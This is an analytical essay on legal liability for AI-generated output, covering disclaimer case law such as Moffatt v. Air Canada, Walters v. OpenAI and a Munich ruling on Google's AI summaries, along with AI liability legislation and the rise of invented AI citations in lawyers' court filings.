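In *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, Liu (2017) finds that financial analysts had better information about British companies after the signature rule, partly because audits had improved. *The facade of accountability* reaches the opposite conclusion about the audits. It compares British companies with those in four European markets that already required signatures, and finds that discretionary accruals rose in Britain after the rule. Managers also altered profits more through business decisions, such as when to spend money. According to this paper, the signature reassured investors without making the accounts more reliable.

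These studies report effects in opposite directions on nearly the same measure, so the result evidently depends on which companies researchers use for comparison. The British evidence suggests an improvement, but is too weak to rely on.

The American evidence shows how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison can be. Burke and colleagues (2018) found that discretionary accruals fell in the first year of the naming rule, and interpreted this as a sign that accountability had worked. In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) also saw signs of improvement when they compared the same companies a year apart. They then added two comparison groups: companies that had already been disclosing their audit partner at shareholder meetings, and companies whose audit reports came out just before the rule took effect.

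With these comparisons, eight of the nine measures of audit quality showed no significant effect. The exception was that companies recognised bad news in their accounts somewhat sooner. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the companies that already disclosed the partner, but not relative to the other group. The study was precise enough to rule out large effects on the other eight measures, though it covers only the first year. (Chan Li is an author of both this study and the favourable British one.)

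Signing might have worked better than naming for several reasons. The American regulator argued in 2009 that "the act of signing itself" would make partners feel more accountable, but dropped the idea after audit firms opposed it. A form that names the partner weeks later may not have the same effect. The firms also said that regulatory inspections and concern for their reputations already made partners feel accountable, and the United States has more lawsuits than other countries. If the firms were right, there was little room for improvement, as with the airline pilots who did not respond to added accountability in the simulator. The partner's firm and client had also always known who she was, so only outsiders learned her name from the new form.

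The naming rule also did little to change who was liable for a bad audit. Audit firms had worried that naming partners in the report would expose them to more lawsuits, and the separate form was a compromise that reduced this risk. The rule therefore tests the effect of publicity more than the effect of liability. Its results are a reason for caution about any AI policy that requires a named reviewer but doesn't change how much she and her employer have to lose.

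### How closely these cases resemble checking AI output

Companies seem to have checked more when they had to pay for losses that customers used to bear, if they could do something about those losses. The best evidence for this is the transfer-fraud rule, and the cash-machine comparison also supports it. But neither has a comparison group like the one that overturned the first results on American audits. When companies were liable for only one kind of error, as with credit ratings, they became more cautious but not clearly more accurate. Publicity alone had little effect on American auditors or British banks.

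How far each case applies to AI depends on who can find errors, whether those errors become known, and how the company can avoid liability without checking.

| Case | Who can find the error | When it comes to light | How to avoid liability without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash machines | The bank, from its own records | When the customer reads her statement, if she notices | Blame the customer |
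| Transfer fraud | Both payment firms, and sometimes the customer | Usually within six months, but later for investment scams | Block payments or turn away risky customers |
| Credit ratings | The agency, but only as a matter of judgment | When a borrower defaults, but rarely if the rating is too low | Lower the rating or withhold it |
| Audits | The audit team | When someone uncovers a misstatement, if anyone does | Sign without doing more work |

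A chatbot that answers questions about a company's own policies is most like a British cash machine. In both cases, the company holds the records that would settle a dispute, the customer cannot inspect its systems, and many errors go unrecorded. If Air Canada had succeeded in arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, Moffatt would have been in much the same position as a bank customer with a phantom withdrawal. There is good reason to expect that a disclaimer would reduce checking in this setting.

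Medical, legal or financial advice from an AI is more like a credit rating. It often involves judgment, and there is usually a cautious answer that is unlikely to get anyone sued. Liability could still improve such advice, but it would probably also lead to vaguer answers and more referrals to professionals. A regulator would have to measure how useful the answers were as well as how often they were wrong.

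An employee who approves AI drafts is in a similar position to an audit partner, but usually has less at stake. Auditors hold professional licences, face inspections and have long careers that depend on their reputations. If naming them publicly changed little, that may be because they were already careful. An employee without those pressures might respond more to being named, or might simply sign the drafts without checking them.

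The transfer-fraud case may be too favourable a guide to AI, because a payment firm can apply one monitoring system to millions of transfers, so checking each one costs very little. Some AI output can be checked this way too. For example, an airline can have software compare every fare its chatbot quotes with the fare table. But a person has to read each legal memo or medical summary, and each one costs just as much to check as the last. A deployer that became liable for both kinds of output would probably automate the fare checks quickly, but would have much more reason to hedge or withdraw the memos.

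## When does the law let a deployer disclaim responsibility for AI output?

A disclaimer weakens a deployer's reason to check only as far as the deployer expects it to hold up, but even a disclaimer that will probably fail can stop the deployer from checking. In the earlier example, a $300 check was worthwhile for a deployer that bore more than 37.5% of the loss from errors. Suppose half of misled customers claim and win, so the deployer's share is 50% and it checks. If it adds a disclaimer with a 40% chance of defeating each claim, its share falls to 30% and it stops checking.

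Few courts have ruled on AI disclaimers, so deployers have to guess how likely one is to hold up in court. They can start from the older law on careless statements.

### Careless statements in English law

In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency wanted to know whether its client Easipower could pay its bills. Easipower's bankers, Heller & Partners, replied that the company could meet its ordinary business commitments. The agency relied on this and lost more than £17,000 when Easipower went into liquidation. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that someone who gives careless information can be liable for the financial loss it causes, even without a contract, but only if they assumed responsibility for the information and the other person reasonably relied on it. The agency lost the case because Heller had given its reference "without responsibility".

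On this reasoning, a disclaimer prevents a duty of care from arising. A deployer that puts a notice under its chat window could likewise argue that it never took responsibility for the answers and so had no duty to get them right.

*Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989) limited this argument. Mrs Smith was buying a modest house, and her mortgage lender had a surveyor value it. She paid for the valuation and received a copy of the report. The surveyor reported that the house needed no essential repairs. Someone had removed the chimney breasts, but the surveyor had not checked whether the chimneys above were still properly supported, and they later collapsed. Both the mortgage application and the report disclaimed responsibility to her.

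Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business could exclude liability for financial loss caused by its negligence only if the exclusion was reasonable. It could not exclude liability for death or injury. The surveyor's side argued that the disclaimer had prevented any duty from arising, so there was no liability for the Act to control. The House of Lords rejected this argument because it would have let businesses avoid the Act through careful wording, and then found the disclaimer unreasonable.

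Lord Griffiths, one of the judges, set out four questions for deciding whether a disclaimer is reasonable. Did the two sides have equal bargaining power? Could the person have got advice elsewhere, given the cost and time? How difficult was the task? What would be the practical effects of upholding or rejecting the disclaimer, including which side could better bear the loss or insure against it?

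Most of the answers would go against an airline that disclaimed its chatbot's statements about fares. Passengers cannot negotiate the terms, the airline can easily state its own rules, and it can absorb the cost of a wrong refund promise better than the passenger can. The passenger might be able to find the correct page in a minute, though, which would help the airline. The deployer of a general-purpose chatbot that answers a hard tax question has a better case, since the task is difficult, the loss could be very large and the reader may be able to consult an accountant. Lord Griffiths also thought a surveyor might reasonably disclaim responsibility for an expensive or commercial building, whose buyer can pay for a separate survey. Courts are likely to be more tolerant of AI disclaimers between businesses too.

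Since 2015, a separate fairness test in the Consumer Rights Act has protected British consumers, while the 1977 Act still governs dealings between businesses. Singapore has its own version of the 1977 Act. In Business Times' *Chatbot glitches* (2025), two Singapore lawyers argue that courts are unlikely to find a standard term disclaiming AI errors reasonable. They rely partly on a ruling that a lawyer was negligent to file unverified AI citations. A lawyer's duties in court are quite different from a shop's duties to its customers, so this is a prediction about the law and not yet a rule. They also say that a business can make its disclaimer more reasonable by linking each answer to the actual policy and sending risky queries to a person, which fits Lord Griffiths' questions. A reasonableness test that worked this way would reward some checking even when the disclaimer succeeded.

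### The disclaimer Air Canada never produced

Air Canada lost the most famous AI liability case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), but the case did not test a disclaimer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal said Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, the Canadian counterpart of the claim in *Hedley Byrne*. He had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was wrong, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it and that he lost money as a result.

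Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but gave no reason. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

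The airline also pointed out that Moffatt could have found the correct rule, which was on a page the chatbot's answer linked to. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, or why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot.

Finally, Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but did not give the tribunal a copy. Rivers therefore found that the airline had not proved a contractual defence. He did not decide whether those terms, or any others, would have protected it.

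Rivers found that Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable because Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. A warning that the chatbot made mistakes would have been most relevant to this finding and might have changed it, but the decision does not settle that question. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

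### The warnings that helped OpenAI

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, warnings did help the defendant. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. According to Tedone's *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026), the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025, for three reasons that were each enough to defeat the claim.

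One reason OpenAI won was that ChatGPT's answer was not defamatory. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that a statement is defamatory in Georgia only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. The court asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the answer. Judge Tracie Cason noted that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes gave inaccurate information, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025).

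But Riehl had much more than a warning to go on. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that Riehl sat on the foundation's board, knew that AI systems invent things, and knew that his version of ChatGPT had no information from after the lawsuit began. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

The court also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Because Walters was a public figure, he had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could invent facts. But he had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known this particular answer would probably be false. The court's remaining reason was that Walters could not recover any damages.

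A liability exclusion in OpenAI's terms could not have bound Walters, who was a third party. The warnings helped OpenAI because they affected what Riehl could reasonably believe about Walters. Developers and deployers can therefore use warnings to reduce their liability to people who never agreed to their terms.

In the experiments, general warnings had little effect on how much people relied on AI, but a court may still assume that a reasonable reader takes notice of them. A warning could then protect the company that issues it even if most readers trust the output as much as before. *Walters* doesn't go that far, because Riehl was sceptical of the accusation and checked it. A court could reach a different result if the reader had believed the accusation and repeated it on air.

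### Google tries the same defence in Delaware

Google relied on *Walters* when the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued it over 22 statements by its AI systems, including false accusations of rape and a false claim that he had a criminal record. Google argued that no reasonable person would rely on the statements given its accuracy warnings, and that the warnings also counted against any finding of malice. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case on July 24, 2026 (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

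Adams left the effect of the warnings to be decided after both sides had exchanged evidence. Starbuck's complaint did not mention the warnings and Google had not supplied them as an exhibit, so she could not tell what they said, how prominent they were or which users saw them. The court in *Walters* had ruled only after that stage, with unchallenged expert testimony about what users saw. Delaware law is also less demanding in that a claimant need not prove that anyone believed the statement.

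Starbuck's argument about malice is stronger than Walters' in that he says he told Google about the problem well before the 22 statements appeared, first in public posts from December 2023 and later in two letters that reached its legal department. If he can prove that Google knew and did nothing, a general warning to users may not help it much. He also makes a stranger allegation, that Google deliberately designed its AI to damage him, and his evidence is the AI's own "admission". His estimate that 2,843,917 people received false statements also comes from the AI. Adams accepted both allegations for now, because at this stage a Delaware court asks only whether a claim could possibly succeed.

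Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck had earlier brought a similar case against Meta and dropped it. That case therefore produced no ruling on warnings either.

### Google's search summaries in Munich

The clearest rejection of the idea that readers can check AI output for themselves comes from Germany. In January 2026, Google suggested "scam" as a search term to people who typed in the name of a Munich publisher. If they selected it, an AI summary (an "AI Overview") described the publisher as known for dubious practices and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. The AI had apparently confused the publisher with other companies.

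The publisher's lawyers emailed Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. A search on February 10 still produced a similar summary. On February 24 Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment the summary had changed and included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

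On May 28, LG München I ordered Google to stop making most of the statements about the publisher and its subsidiary, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. Earlier German rulings had protected search engines from having to check the pages they link to. The court found that this protection did not apply because the AI summaries were Google's own statements. The AI had evaluated the search results in its own words, and none of the sources contained its most damaging claims. The first source it cited mentioned neither company.

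At the hearing, Google argued that users could check the summary by following the links, and that they knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that speakers are not normally excused just because further research could prove their statements false. German law already applies this principle to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. The summary was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it. The court added that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to open every link to verify it.

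The court's remark about unreliability leaves open the possibility that a warning could have helped Google. Users could find further information about the source only by clicking on three dots beside the summary. A prominent notice might have weakened one of the court's reasons, though not its view that Google must answer for claims it originates.

Saying that AI wrote the text may even have hurt Google's case. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because an algorithm's output does not express anyone's conviction.

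The ruling also addresses who is able to check. A search engine cannot easily investigate whether a stranger's web page is true, but Google could compare its own summary with the pages it drew on. That check would have exposed the false connection here. Software could do at least some of this checking, and would have to, given the scale. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second. The estimate applies a 10% error rate to 5 trillion searches a year, which assumes that every search produces a summary, but even a small fraction of 16,000 a second would be far too many for people to review.

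It is less clear how much checking the ruling requires. The court considered limiting the duty to cases where someone has complained, but did not have to decide, because the publishers had complained twice. It rejected limiting the duty to obvious violations. Many people will never find out about false summaries of them, so they won't complain. If later courts require a complaint first, Google will have a strong reason to investigate complaints but little new reason to check summaries before anyone sees them.

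The order is interim, and by mid-June Google was set to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Google's public response repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify" (The Decoder, 2026, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*).

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view of similar summaries. A perfume company objected that Google's AI was recommending cheaper "scent twins" of its products. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the court found that users would see the text as a search format based on other people's websites, not as Google's own advertising. The two rulings can be reconciled because the perfume company was suing over its trademarks, and the summaries matched their sources and included a link for each statement.

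Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) supports the Berlin approach and warns that treating every summary as the search engine's own statement could lead search engines to remove too much content. The experience of the credit rating agencies makes this worry reasonable. Google could avoid liability by refusing to summarise anything negative about a company, which would also protect real scams.

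### Why a warning helps in some cases and not in others

| Case | Who sued | What the claim depended on | Role of the warning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | The reader | Carelessness and reasonable reliance | Untested, because the airline did not produce its terms | The reader won |
| *Walters* | A third party | What the reader could reasonably believe, and the developer's fault | The reader had seen repeated warnings | The developer won |
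| *Starbuck* | A third party | Whether others received the statements, and Google's knowledge or recklessness | Left until the evidence is available | The case continues |
| Munich | Third parties | Whether the false statements were Google's own | The summary itself contained no warning | Interim order against Google |

Warnings are most likely to defeat claims that depend on reasonable reliance, because they are addressed to the person who relied. In defamation they matter only indirectly, by affecting how a reader understands the statement. They matter least when a court only has to decide whether to order someone to stop making a false statement. The Munich publishers did not have to show that Google was at fault, because they sought an order rather than damages. If Walters had needed to show only that ChatGPT's statement was false and damaging, OpenAI's efforts to prevent errors would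 have been no defence.

For the same reason, the Munich ruling costs Google less than its reputation suggests. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs and would face fines if it repeated the false statements, but the order did not compensate the publishers for sales they had already lost. In the economic model, the ruling raises Google's responsibility share mainly for errors it already knows about.

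Presentation also made a difference. Riehl was having a private conversation with a chatbot he distrusted, about a lawsuit he knew something about. Google showed its summary to anyone who searched, above the ordinary results, as an answer that began with "Yes". Moffatt was using an airline's own website to ask about the airline's rules. The more a company presents AI output as an authoritative answer, the harder it will be for the company to argue that nobody should have believed it. A deployer can respond by checking the output or by making it look less authoritative, which is usually cheaper.

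### Laws that override disclaimers

Legislators can make a disclaimer ineffective whatever its wording. The European Union has done this for some kinds of harm in its revised Product Liability Directive. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A company cannot limit or exclude this liability by contract. Warnings are not an easy way around it either, because according to the directive's preamble, they cannot by themselves make an otherwise defective product safe.

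The directive also helps injured people prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity would make the defect excessively difficult to prove. This matters for AI because injured people can rarely find out why a system failed.

However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data, and it excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation, and only individuals can claim. It would not have helped Moffatt recover his fare even if he had lived in the EU, and it would not have helped the Munich publishers.

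The directive may not apply even when bad advice injures someone, because its preamble distinguishes products from information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the previous directive that wrong advice in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose is more like that newspaper or more like a faulty medical device.

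The directive is also aimed mainly at developers. A deployer can be liable if it substantially modifies a system or presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its own name on the product. A hospital that simply uses another company's chatbot will usually be liable under other laws, if at all.

American states have mostly restricted the defences available in court rather than disclaimers. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. This rules out the argument Rivers attributed to Air Canada. But the law preserves other defences, so a deployer can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly to blame, and it can still point to a warning. AB 316 will therefore increase checking only if deployers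 had expected the autonomy defence to work.

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 similarly bars a business that breaks a consumer law covered by the Act from defending itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. A state agency enforces these laws, so a deployer may face a penalty even if no customer sues. Utah also requires some businesses to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Amendments in 2025 added a safe harbour from penalties under this disclosure rule for businesses whose systems disclose clearly from the start that they are AI. The safe harbour does not excuse false statements, so a business cannot disclaim responsibility for them by labelling its system as AI.

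### Two opposite proposals in Congress

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers immunity from civil claims over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish specified information about how its system works, what it is meant to do and where it tends to fail. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct, and the professional would remain responsible to the client.

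In De Chiara and colleagues' model, holding only the deployer liable works well if deployers can observe how accurate a system is. The RISE Act is therefore a better idea than a simple exclusion, provided the disclosures show how often the system is wrong at the tasks professionals use it for. General test scores would not be enough. A radiologist, for example, needs to know how often a system misses a fracture, which she can't learn from its score on a medical exam.

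The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers under federal product liability law for defective AI systems. It would also void contract terms that waive customers' rights or unreasonably limit the developer's liability. Developers would have more reason to improve their systems. The effect on deployers is less certain, because a hospital that expects the developer to pay for errors has less reason to look for them, unless it remains liable for its own carelessness.

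Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first.

### Disclaimers that would fail in court

A disclaimer can reduce a deployer's liability in practice, even if no court would enforce it, by discouraging customers from making claims. In experiments with American tenants, the legal scholar Meirav Furth-Matzkin found that people who had read an unenforceable clause in a lease were much more likely to accept a cost that the law placed on the landlord. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with AI terms, but a customer who reads that a company is not responsible for its chatbot's mistakes similarly has no easy way of knowing whether that is true.

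Moffatt's case shows how much persistence a small claim can take. He first asked for the refund in November 2022. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but offered him a $200 coupon instead of the refund. He turned it down, represented himself before the tribunal and won in February 2024. The award was $650.88 in Canadian dollars, or $812.02 with interest and fees. A customer who had seen a term excluding liability for chatbot errors might well have taken the coupon.

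Suppose again that half of misled customers would claim and win. If a disclaimer that always fails in court persuades half of those customers not to claim, the deployer's share of the loss falls from 50% to 25%. This is a bigger reduction than the deployer got from the disclaimer with a 40% chance of succeeding, and it is enough to make the deployer stop checking. Courts can do little about this, because customers who are put off never bring a case. A regulator could do more by penalising companies for using such terms at all.

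## Why do lawyers, who cannot disclaim, still file unchecked AI output?

A lawyer cannot escape responsibility for a brief by adding a note that AI wrote it and may have made mistakes. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) explains that a long-standing rule makes lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings, however they produced them. But some lawyers still cite cases that don't exist, so responsibility alone is not enough to get AI output checked. By October 2026, a public database listed 587 American cases in which a lawyer's filing appeared to contain material invented by AI.

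### The duty to check and the penalties

In England and Wales, the leading case is *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), in which the High Court set out lawyers' duties and the penalties for breaching them. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* summarises both. Lawyers must not mislead the court or make arguments that are not properly arguable, and a lawyer who relies on an invented case breaches these duties. The court can criticise her publicly, order her to pay costs or refer her to her regulator. It can also start contempt proceedings or refer her to the police. (The council is consulting on whether lawyers should have to declare some uses of AI as well.)

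In American federal courts, the main rule is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires lawyers to make a "reasonable inquiry" into the facts and law in anything they file. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) traces how courts have applied it to AI since *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first federal case about invented citations. The lawyers in *Mata* had used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's motion to dismiss their client's injury claim. They stood by the fake cases when challenged, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

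From 1983, Rule 11 required judges to sanction every violation they found. Critics said this discouraged lawyers from making novel arguments, so in 1993 the Supreme Court made sanctions optional and limited them to what is needed for deterrence. It also added a safe harbour. A party seeking sanctions must first notify the other side, and a lawyer who withdraws or corrects the filing within 21 days avoids any penalty. The party who found the error then cannot use the rule to recover what it spent finding it.

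Judges can also impose sanctions on their own initiative, without the safe harbour, but some then require proof of bad faith. A lawyer who cites an invented case may therefore not be sanctioned, even though she cannot disclaim responsibility for it.

### How many cases there are

The database belongs to Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher. It mainly lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, as Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By November 23, 2026, it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

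Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October 2026 and found that, of 1,492 American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Britain has far fewer recorded cases, but they continued after *Ayinde*. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reports that a British tracker reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a case in which a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had invented, in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies.

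The worldwide total may now be growing more slowly. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first part of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the apparent slowdown mainly to better AI models and tools.

Some of this fall will probably disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. Ochsner reports in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that he was then finding five or six a day. Even at that rate, he must have added more than 150 of the pre-2026 cases after the year ended.

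### What the count cannot show

The count does not measure what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented material, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are. If lawyers used AI for ten times as many filings but checked them carefully enough to halve the share with invented material, the number of such filings would still rise fivefold.

AI use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. A study of federal filings by people representing themselves, which Georgetown Law describes and criticises, estimated that AI-generated text in those filings rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026.

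Growth in the number of users cannot by itself explain the latest rise in cases involving American lawyers. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private firms already used generative AI at work, so the number of users could not quite have doubled after that. Yet the monthly number of cases involving lawyers in 2026 was more than twice the 2025 figure. Lawyers may be using AI for more of their filings or checking its output less, or courts may be catching more of the errors.

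Courts and opposing lawyers now know what to look for. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth in cases, because better detection should also have uncovered many more from 2023 and 2024. But judges rarely reread old briefs, so most errors missed then would remain unnoticed.

### Whether sanctions have worked

Nobody seems to have measured whether sanctions, publicity or orders to certify AI use made lawyers check more. The evidence so far comes from cases that courts happened to catch. Courts adopted certification orders at different times, so a researcher could take random samples of filings from courts with and without such orders and look up every citation.

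Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, nevertheless cites legal practice as a case where sanctions keep people checking. In the paper's model, people check when their ability to tell good work from bad, multiplied by the stakes, at least equals the effort of checking. Sanctions raise the stakes, so, Cao writes, "Attorneys now check AI-generated briefs before filing."

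Cao's evidence is two court documents from 2023, the sanctions order in *Mata* and an order requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI. They show that courts wanted lawyers to check AI output, but not whether lawyers did. Nearly all the American lawyer cases in the database came later. The model also leaves out the chance that an error goes unnoticed, which reduces the stakes however severe the penalty.

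Rodriguez concludes the opposite, that sanctions have "failed to deter" lawyers. This also goes further than the evidence, because there might have been many more cases without sanctions. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. The counts show that some lawyers don't check, but they are consistent with most lawyers checking.

People who represent themselves provide a rough comparison group. They use similar AI tools and can be fined or lose their cases, but they have no licence or legal career at risk. If the growing number of sanctions had made lawyers much more careful, lawyers' share of new cases should have shrunk. In October 2025, Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* counted 114 American cases involving lawyers and 160 involving people representing themselves, so lawyers made up 42%. Lawyers accounted for about 39% of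 the cases added to the database over the next year.

This small change is not good evidence that sanctions worked or that they failed, because AI use may have grown at different rates in the two groups.

Courts have become harsher since then. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* puts American penalties at about $145,000 for the first quarter of 2026, nearly all of it in March. In June, after both sides in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* cited invented cases, a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from the district for two years (Steptoe, *The Weekly Inference*). New cases fell over the same period, but AI models were also improving, so they might have fallen without the harsher penalties.

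### A large penalty with a small chance of detection

The responsibility share helps explain why a lawyer might not check AI output even when a penalty could damage her career. Suppose an AI-drafted brief has a 10% chance of containing an invented case, which would cost the client, the opponent and the court a total of $20,000. Checking the citations would catch it, but would take $600 worth of the lawyer's time. The check is worthwhile overall because it avoids an expected loss of $2,000, but the lawyer gains from it only if she bears more than 30% of that loss.

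Suppose also that getting caught would cost her $50,000 in fines and lost business. If she puts the chance of that at 10%, an invented case costs her $5,000 on average, so her share is 25% and she doesn't check. She would check if she put the chance above 12%.

Fines alone would rarely be enough to make lawyers check. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 American lawyer cases, and the median was $3,000. In the example, a lawyer who expected to lose only $3,000 would not check even if she were certain to be caught. The harm can be much greater than the fine. Rodriguez cites a case in which the court approved payment for about 253 hours of legal work related to filings with fictitious citations.

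Many lawyers who are caught apparently go unpunished. Of the 587 cases in the database, 116 list a professional sanction and 158 list a dollar amount. More than half therefore list neither, although some records are incomplete. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a federal appeal in which the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care, although a dissenting judge found "an astonishing number" of false citations.

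An invented case can also get past a judge. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the husband's lawyer drafted an order that relied on nonexistent cases, and a Georgia trial court signed it. Another judge, Michael Wilner, admitted that false authorities had persuaded or at least intrigued him until he tried to read them.

These cases show that detection and punishment are uncertain, but nobody has asked lawyers how likely they think they are to be caught. Some behaviour is also hard to explain as a calculated risk, because someone who has just been caught should expect closer scrutiny and take more care. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers involved in more than one case, including one involved in four within 30 days. NYSBA's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes a New York case in which a lawyer filed more than half of the invented citations after learning of the problem.

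### Not knowing the risk

A lawyer who doesn't know that AI invents cases has no reason to check for them, however severe the penalty. If the lawyer in the example believed AI did this in one brief in 1,000, she would value the check at $50 or less, even if she were certain the court would notice.

Ignorance was a plausible explanation at first. The lawyers in *Mata* did not realise that ChatGPT could invent cases, and Pfefferkorn found that many later lawyers had not understood the risk either. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* quotes a court's account of one who did not check his quotations because he was unaware of the risk. However, lawyers have an incentive to claim ignorance, since some judges impose sanctions only for bad faith.

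AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a judge who wrote that ignorance of the risks of AI "is no longer an excuse" and fined a lawyer $1,000.

A lawyer may know that chatbots invent cases and still trust a specialist product. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools. Vaquill counted 117 American cases involving lawyers that named the AI tool used, and 30 to 40 of them named a product sold to lawyers. Other lawyers may not realise they are using AI. The Guardian, quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), reported that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary case to the High Court, apparently taken from an AI response to an internet search.

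### Leaving the check to someone else

The lawyer who files a brief often did not write it. Out-of-state lawyers commonly work with local counsel, who are licensed to appear in the court hearing the case. In *Withers*, the local lawyers had neither drafted nor reviewed the filings, according to Vaquill's *AI hallucination sanctions tracker*.

When two lawyers are responsible for a brief, each may rely on the other to check it. Suppose the lawyer in the example sees a 20% chance of getting caught, so the $600 check saves her $1,000 on average. If she is 80% sure that a colleague has already checked, it saves her only $200 on average, so she skips it. If her colleague reasons the same way, neither of them checks, although either would have checked if working alone.

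Courts don't always punish everyone responsible. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules but fined only two of them, $3,000 each, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Sparing the local counsel may have been fair, but it gives local lawyers less reason to insist on seeing drafts earlier.

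Delegation within firms cannot explain most of the cases. Half of the 129 firms and offices in Pfefferkorn's sample were lawyers working alone, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Some sole practitioners rely on assistants or outside lawyers, but many presumably had nobody else to check the output.

### Too little time to check

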